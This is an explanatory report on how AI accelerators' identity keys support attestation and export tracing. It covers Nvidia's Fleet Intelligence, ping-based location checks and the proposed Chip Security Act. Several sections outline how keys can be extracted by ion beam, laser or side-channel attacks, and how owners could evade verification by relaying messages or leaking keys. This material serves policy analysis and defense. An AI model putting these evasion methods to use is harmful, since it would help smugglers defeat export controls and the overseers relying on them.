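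Only someone who sees all the responses signed with a key can detect that it has been duplicated. If someone uses a stolen key to answer a regulator in one country and a customer in another, neither will notice unless they compare records.

The company could also have the hidden accelerators answer the verifier over a network connection to the approved site, without stealing any keys. Every signature would come from the right chip, and there would be no duplicates, so the verifier would have to find out where the chips were as well as which ones were answering.

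### Keeping the key inside

Tamper sensors are the most direct defense against extraction. *Tamper Resistance* reports that in 1995 the chipmaker STM began covering smart-card chips with a fine sensor line zigzagging across the surface. If the chip detects a break or short circuit in the line when it powers up, it erases its keys.

The mesh does nothing while the power is off, so an attacker can then use a focused-ion-beam machine to get through it without breaking the circuit. Laboratories rent out these machines for about $100 an hour, although operating one well takes skill. This method suits an attack on a key stored in fuses, but to get a key from a physically unclonable function (PUF), the attacker has to work on a running chip, whose sensors can respond.

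An attacker can also avoid a mesh on the front of the chip by going through the back. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) describes ways to read secrets by shining a laser through the silicon. The equipment costs about $100,000 to $1 million. Many modern chips sit face down in their packages, so the back is easy to reach, sometimes without any preparation.

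Attackers who have learned to find the secrets in one chip can apply the same model to every chip of that type. If they used a $1 million machine on 10,000 accelerators, the machine would cost $100 per key, and each chip would also take time to attack. The transistors in a recent accelerator are so small that a laser spot would cover many of them at once, which should make the method harder to use.

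Side-channel attacks don't require opening the chip. The current a chip draws depends slightly on the data it is processing, so an attacker who measures the current over many signatures may be able to work out the key. According to *Tamper Resistance*, all the smart cards on the market in 1998 were highly vulnerable to this attack, which delayed the industry for a couple of years. A common defense is to mix the key with fresh random numbers during each calculation, which weakens the connection between the key and the current.

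Designers can also use the most valuable key less often. The H100, for example, signs its reports with a separate attestation key instead of its identity key. This gives an attacker fewer chances to take measurements while the identity key is in use, but an owner could create more by restarting the GPU thousands of times.

A secure element can also reveal its key through its own commands. Anderson and Mike Bond found that someone with access to the host computer could make the IBM 4758's banking application leak keys or PINs by sending it a series of permitted commands, although Anderson's team never broke the device's hardware. A secure element that only signs attestations needs far fewer commands, so its designers have fewer chances to make this kind of mistake.

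### Revoking a stolen key

If a key is stolen, the manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate. But someone has to notice the theft first, and the original chip may keep working normally. Warning signs include duplicate responses and a response from a chip that its owner has reported destroyed.

Revocation by the manufacturer can also be slow. Sakurai proposes that the organization managing a group of machines issue its own certificate for each chip's ID, so that it can revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. The additional check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors. The scheme assumes the organization is honest and keeps attackers away from its machines. If the owner is the suspect, an inspectorate would have to issue and revoke these certificates instead.

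Revocation works best for isolated thefts. If attackers have a method that works on every chip of a model, they can move to another chip when one key is revoked. Revoking every certificate for that model would also reject all the honest owners' chips, and new firmware can't replace a fused identity key.

An accelerator still works after its key is revoked, so an owner who wanted to remove a chip from the register could leak its key on purpose, wait for the revocation and keep using the chip. To prevent this, the rules would have to require owners to hand over revoked chips or submit them for inspection.

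### Binding a signature to one session and one machine

Revoking a certificate doesn't solve the problem of borrowed signatures, since nobody has stolen the key. One remedy is to have the chip sign something that only it can use. For each connection, the chip generates a temporary key pair and signs the verifier's nonce *c* together with the temporary public key *pk*<sub>T</sub>:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*c* ‖ *pk*<sub>T</sub>))

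The verifier then encrypts its data with *pk*<sub>T</sub>. A machine in the middle can relay the messages but can't read them without the temporary private key.

Attested TLS combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that protects most web connections, but it is hard to implement securely. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of binding an attestation to a connection, and none prevented relay attacks. The weakness affects products including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. Sakurai, however, argues that an attack on the stronger versions succeeds only if a private key leaks.

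*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a way to check that the attestation comes from the machine the verifier is talking to. One program on the machine receives the verifier's request, and another helps produce the attestation. Each derives a key from the hardware it runs on. The second program encrypts the nonce with its key, and the first tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has forwarded the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

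Pairing the CPU with the GPU wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail, because someone who steals a CPU's key can impersonate that CPU to a GPU in another building.

These session checks don't reveal where a chip is. If chip 4711 is in a hidden data center and its owner relays the verifier's messages there, the chip can still generate the temporary key, sign it and decrypt the data.

### Would these defenses stop a state?

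No published test shows that an accelerator's identity key can withstand an attack by a state with physical access to the chip. Some of the best evidence for tamper resistance in general comes from the IBM 4758, which Anderson's team attacked from 2000 to 2005. But the lack of a published break is weak evidence of security against states, because a university team has far less money and equipment than an intelligence agency, and an agency that had broken the device would have had good reason to keep it secret.

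*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the gap between today's commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access is "substantial but is narrowing". It argues for tamper-evident hardware, backed by inspections like those for nuclear material, rather than unbreakable hardware.

This approach works for stolen keys only if the attack leaves a trace. A hole cut by an ion beam is visible under a microscope, but measuring a chip's current or shining a laser through its exposed back may leave no mark on the silicon. Inspectors would then have to use seals, cameras and records of when the accelerator stopped responding to check whether someone had removed it from its server.

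States could also test the chips before relying on them. Each side could choose accelerators at random from the production line and give its own laboratories a year to extract the keys. A laboratory that succeeded might keep the method secret for later use, so each side would have to trust its own results more than its rival's.

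## How are chip identities used to trace exported accelerators?

An owner who hides accelerators can relay a verifier's messages to them and return genuine signatures from the right chips, but the relay takes time. The verifier can measure that time to calculate the maximum distance to a chip. Export enforcers hope to find smuggled accelerators this way, and a bill before the US Congress names such measurements as one way for exporters to comply.

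Tracing exported chips is meant to curb smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is rough because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

### Timing a signed reply

The verifier runs a server at a known location, which the bill calls a landmark. The server sends a nonce, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the signer can be no farther away than

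200,000 km/s × 0.020 s ÷ 2 = 2,000 km

The division by two accounts for the trip there and back. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km.

An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that a delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which is suspicious in itself. Network congestion also delays replies, so the server should send many nonces and use the fastest answer. If several servers do this, the chip must be within the calculated distance of each.

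Without an identity key, a reply would show only that some computer was near the server. The owner could put a laptop at the approved site and use it to impersonate any chip on the export record. If the reply requires the chip's key, the owner needs either the chip or a copy of the key within that distance.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore. Shenzhen, where vendors openly sell controlled H100s according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is about 2,600 km away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber, but radio signals are faster, at nearly 300,000 km per second. A cautious verifier who gets a reply in 20 milliseconds would therefore allow for a distance of 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen. Putting the server in Singapore solves this, because a chip in the same city can reply much faster. Hanoi is harder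 because it is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a difference of a millisecond or two matters.

Signing also takes time, about 9 milliseconds on a GPU in Gan and Ghodsi's system, which is equivalent to 900 km. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but any variation in it would make the distance less certain. Distance bounding, a better method from cryptography, separates the reply from the signature. The chip picks a random number *r* in advance and sends it as soon as the nonce *c* arrives, and the server times only this reply. The chip then signs *H*(*c* ‖ *r*), however long that takes. A computer near the server can't send *r* early, because the chip doesn't release it until it has received a nonce.

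In practice, location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to only a third of a millisecond of signal delay. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not an approved data center from a secret one across town.

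In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers delay-based checks the most promising approach. They are less precise than GPS but harder to fake. The institute estimates that a software-only system would probably cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The method fails if an owner extracts the key or leaves a separate secure element behind, because either can respond from near the server while the accelerator runs in another country. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by hardware fingerprints instead of keys. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but an owner might be able to record a fingerprint and replay it.

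### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's tool for tracing its GPUs is Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. A small open-source program that operators install on their servers reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs describes a dashboard that shows operators their GPUs' locations, power use, temperatures and workloads, and whether their servers all run the same software versions.

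Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but uses attestation only on the last two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Hopper chips also have the key this requires, and the H100 can sign attestation reports. Because the tool's agent runs on the operator's own servers, an operator could modify it to report H100s that are no longer there. Without attestation, there would be no chip signature to check the report against.

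It is less clear how Nvidia establishes a GPU's location. During private demonstrations of the feature in December 2025, an Nvidia official said that it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The technical documentation also describes grouping equipment by physical site or cloud environment, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Nvidia hasn't said exactly how it will verify locations during the US audits that the tool is meant for. An auditor should ask, because an operator can enter a false address in a list of sites, whereas a timed signature is evidence of where the chip is.

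Accounts also differ on what Nvidia can see. Jacobs writes that the company can tell if its chips appear where they aren't permitted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary product, and Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for two groups. Early in the month, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would also require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the US, which are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI hardware. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export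 controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* quotes Nvidia as saying that the changes are meant to "combat smuggling and diversion". Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

The announcement says that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, equal to roughly 3% of Nvidia's estimated shipments in 2023 alone. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date or list of covered models. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for operators that don't comply.

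The requirement should work best on established companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. It puts less pressure on a shell company that buys one batch of servers through a reseller and then disappears.

### Comparing ways to find a chip

CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of location check. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks (CSET's name for timing a chip's replies) met all four criteria. The table adds what an identity key could contribute to each method.

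| Method | Meets all four of CSET's criteria | What an identity key could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | Yes | Exposes a chip with another chip's serial number |
| Mail-in inspection | No | Shows that the owner delivered the requested chip and not a lookalike |
| Video inspection | No | Shows that the right chip is answering, but not that it is the one on camera |
| Inventory software | No | Makes it harder to list chips that aren't there |
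| Geolocation by GPS | No | Links a position report to a chip, but doesn't stop someone from faking the GPS signal |
| Geolocation by network connections | No | Links the connection to a chip |
| Geolocation by ping | Yes | Stops another computer from answering in the chip's place |

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much each of the two qualifying methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. This strongly supports trying ping-based checks first, but Feldgoise says they have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

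Fleet Intelligence combines inventory software with location reports. Whether it would meet CSET's criteria depends largely on the details that Nvidia hasn't explained.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Later versions give the government more time and exporters more choice.

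Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a detailed version that June as a proposed House amendment. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-center AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo. The amendment names three acceptable mechanisms:

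- regular on-site audits or inventories
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company that keeps secure control of them or from another organization the Secretary considers reliable
- ping-based location checks using a landmark server and secure software or firmware

The Secretary could also accept other methods that give enough confidence. The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", but they don't involve a chip's signature. An exporter could therefore comply without using identity keys, relying instead on people to count chips and read serial numbers. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used a hair dryer to get past this kind of inspection.

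The amendment doesn't direct the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism that requires physical changes to a chip. However, the Secretary would reassess the mechanisms after two years and then annually for three more, and could require better ones. The Secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The final rule could require a report to BIS, the export-control agency, if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted.

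The bill is close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed it.

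Eastland's sources say the text changed little in the final negotiations. If the June deadlines survived and the bill became law on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of the year.

### Are existing chips good enough?

Supporters say the necessary hardware is already in place. The Heritage Foundation argues that Nvidia already offers a location service and that only a mandatory, standardized requirement is missing. The argument is strong for Nvidia's recent GPUs, which have certified identity keys, but weaker for accelerators that aren't known to have them, such as AMD's newest. Companies whose chips have no such keys could still comply through audits.

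Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's November 30 announcement weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, since a company wouldn't normally require its customers to use something it considered impossible. The claim that tracking is untested is still reasonable, because running a tool on 100,000 GPUs whose operators want it to work doesn't show how it performs when an operator wants to make it give false results.

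The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports ping-based checks but concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware. It says such hardware would probably need significant research first, and describes ping-based checks as a cheap deterrent in the meantime, particularly for large data centers, where a smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That reasoning holds only if every chip has to respond with its own key.

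Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that operators could easily route location pings through relay computers (proxies). A proxy can fool systems that guess a user's location from an internet address, but not a timed signature, because the detour adds delay. Hoefer's other objections are harder to answer. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location wouldn't show which. A worldwide record of where advanced chips are would also be an attractive target for spies and thieves. Honest companies would bear most of the burden, including investigating false alarms.

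Collecting less data can reduce the security risk. The Heritage Foundation notes that a delay-based check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other customer data. The server needs only the nonce, the signature, the certificate and the time. Fleet Intelligence collects far more because it is also a product for managing data centers. A regulator worried about privacy could ask for only the location check.

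### Identifying a chip and switching it off

China has objected for a different reason. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to a report of the meeting quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors. When it presented Fleet Intelligence, it said its GPUs have no remote shutdown mechanism or built-in physical trackers, according to Exame.

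The regulator was complaining about two different things. An identity key only signs messages, which can prove which chip sent them but can't turn the chip off. Remote shutdown requires a circuit or firmware that stops the chip from working when it receives an outside command or fails to receive one. Either mechanism can exist without the other. Petrie's off-switch blocks, for example, could disable an accelerator but can't identify it.

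The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, similarly distinguishes location checks from the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s. The Clipper Chip contained keys that let law enforcement read encrypted communications, while the key used in a location check signs nonces and doesn't decrypt anyone's data. The government abandoned the Clipper Chip after a public outcry.

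The group also says that the act explicitly forbids backdoors like the Clipper Chip's. Huizenga's amendment is worded more cautiously. It says only that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism (which stops a chip from working outside a set area), or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. This wording doesn't ban those features.

Foreign customers also have a technical reason to stay suspicious. They can read the source code of Fleet Intelligence's agent and confirm that it only collects data, but much of the GPU's firmware is secret. Only Nvidia can sign that firmware, and customers can't check that a future version won't contain a shutdown command. This concern would exist even without an identity key in the GPU, but a US government location requirement makes it more prominent. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the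 Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but warns that a mandate would make American technology look government-controlled.

However, tracing might benefit some customers. One supporter suggests in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the US might allow more exports to countries it only partly trusts if it could check where the chips were. Huizenga's amendment calls for the Secretary to consider recommending such changes.

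### Chips that don't answer

A location check needs a chip that is running, connected and known to the verifier. Smugglers have every reason to avoid all three.

Accelerators cannot be checked remotely in transit, when they are easiest to divert. Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and each sale is another opportunity to divert it. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. A check that begins when the customer switches the servers on would have started too late to stop these shipments, although a lack of replies from the servers might have raised an alarm sooner.

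US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker shows where a package went, but someone must still check the chips' identities at the destination to confirm that it held the right ones.

Some honest owners keep their data centers offline for security, so a chip that doesn't respond hasn't necessarily been smuggled. The CAIS Action Fund says the act would let these owners use on-site audits instead. An inspector could bring a small server and challenge each chip without an outside connection. The cost would be closer to that of a physical inspection than a ping, and smugglers might also claim to need an offline data center. Regulators would have to decide who could use this option and how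 often inspectors would visit.

The A100 predates Nvidia's on-die root of trust, so new software can't give it the kind of identity that an H100 has. Nvidia has been exploring ways to extend location checks to the A100's generation, according to TRT World, but those checks would need another way to stop a different computer from answering in the chip's place. The act's main requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It wouldn't cover chips that smugglers had already taken into China, and their owners are unlikely to enroll them voluntarily.

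Even for new chips, the verifier needs a list of those that should respond. IAPS therefore recommends combining delay-based checks with a central chip register. If a chip is missing from the register, the verifier won't notice that it has failed to respond. An inspector who later finds the chip could use its certificate to show that it is genuine, but would need sales records to find out who diverted it.

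A chip can also pass every location check while being used by someone its exporter wasn't allowed to supply. Avellar and Grunewald separate checks on a chip's location from checks on who uses it and what they use it for. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation in the US and Singapore for suspected chip diversion, shows why both matter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia studied Megaspeed's GPU deployments and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A complete count would be good evidence that the GPUs hadn't been moved elsewhere, but it couldn't show who had been renting them.
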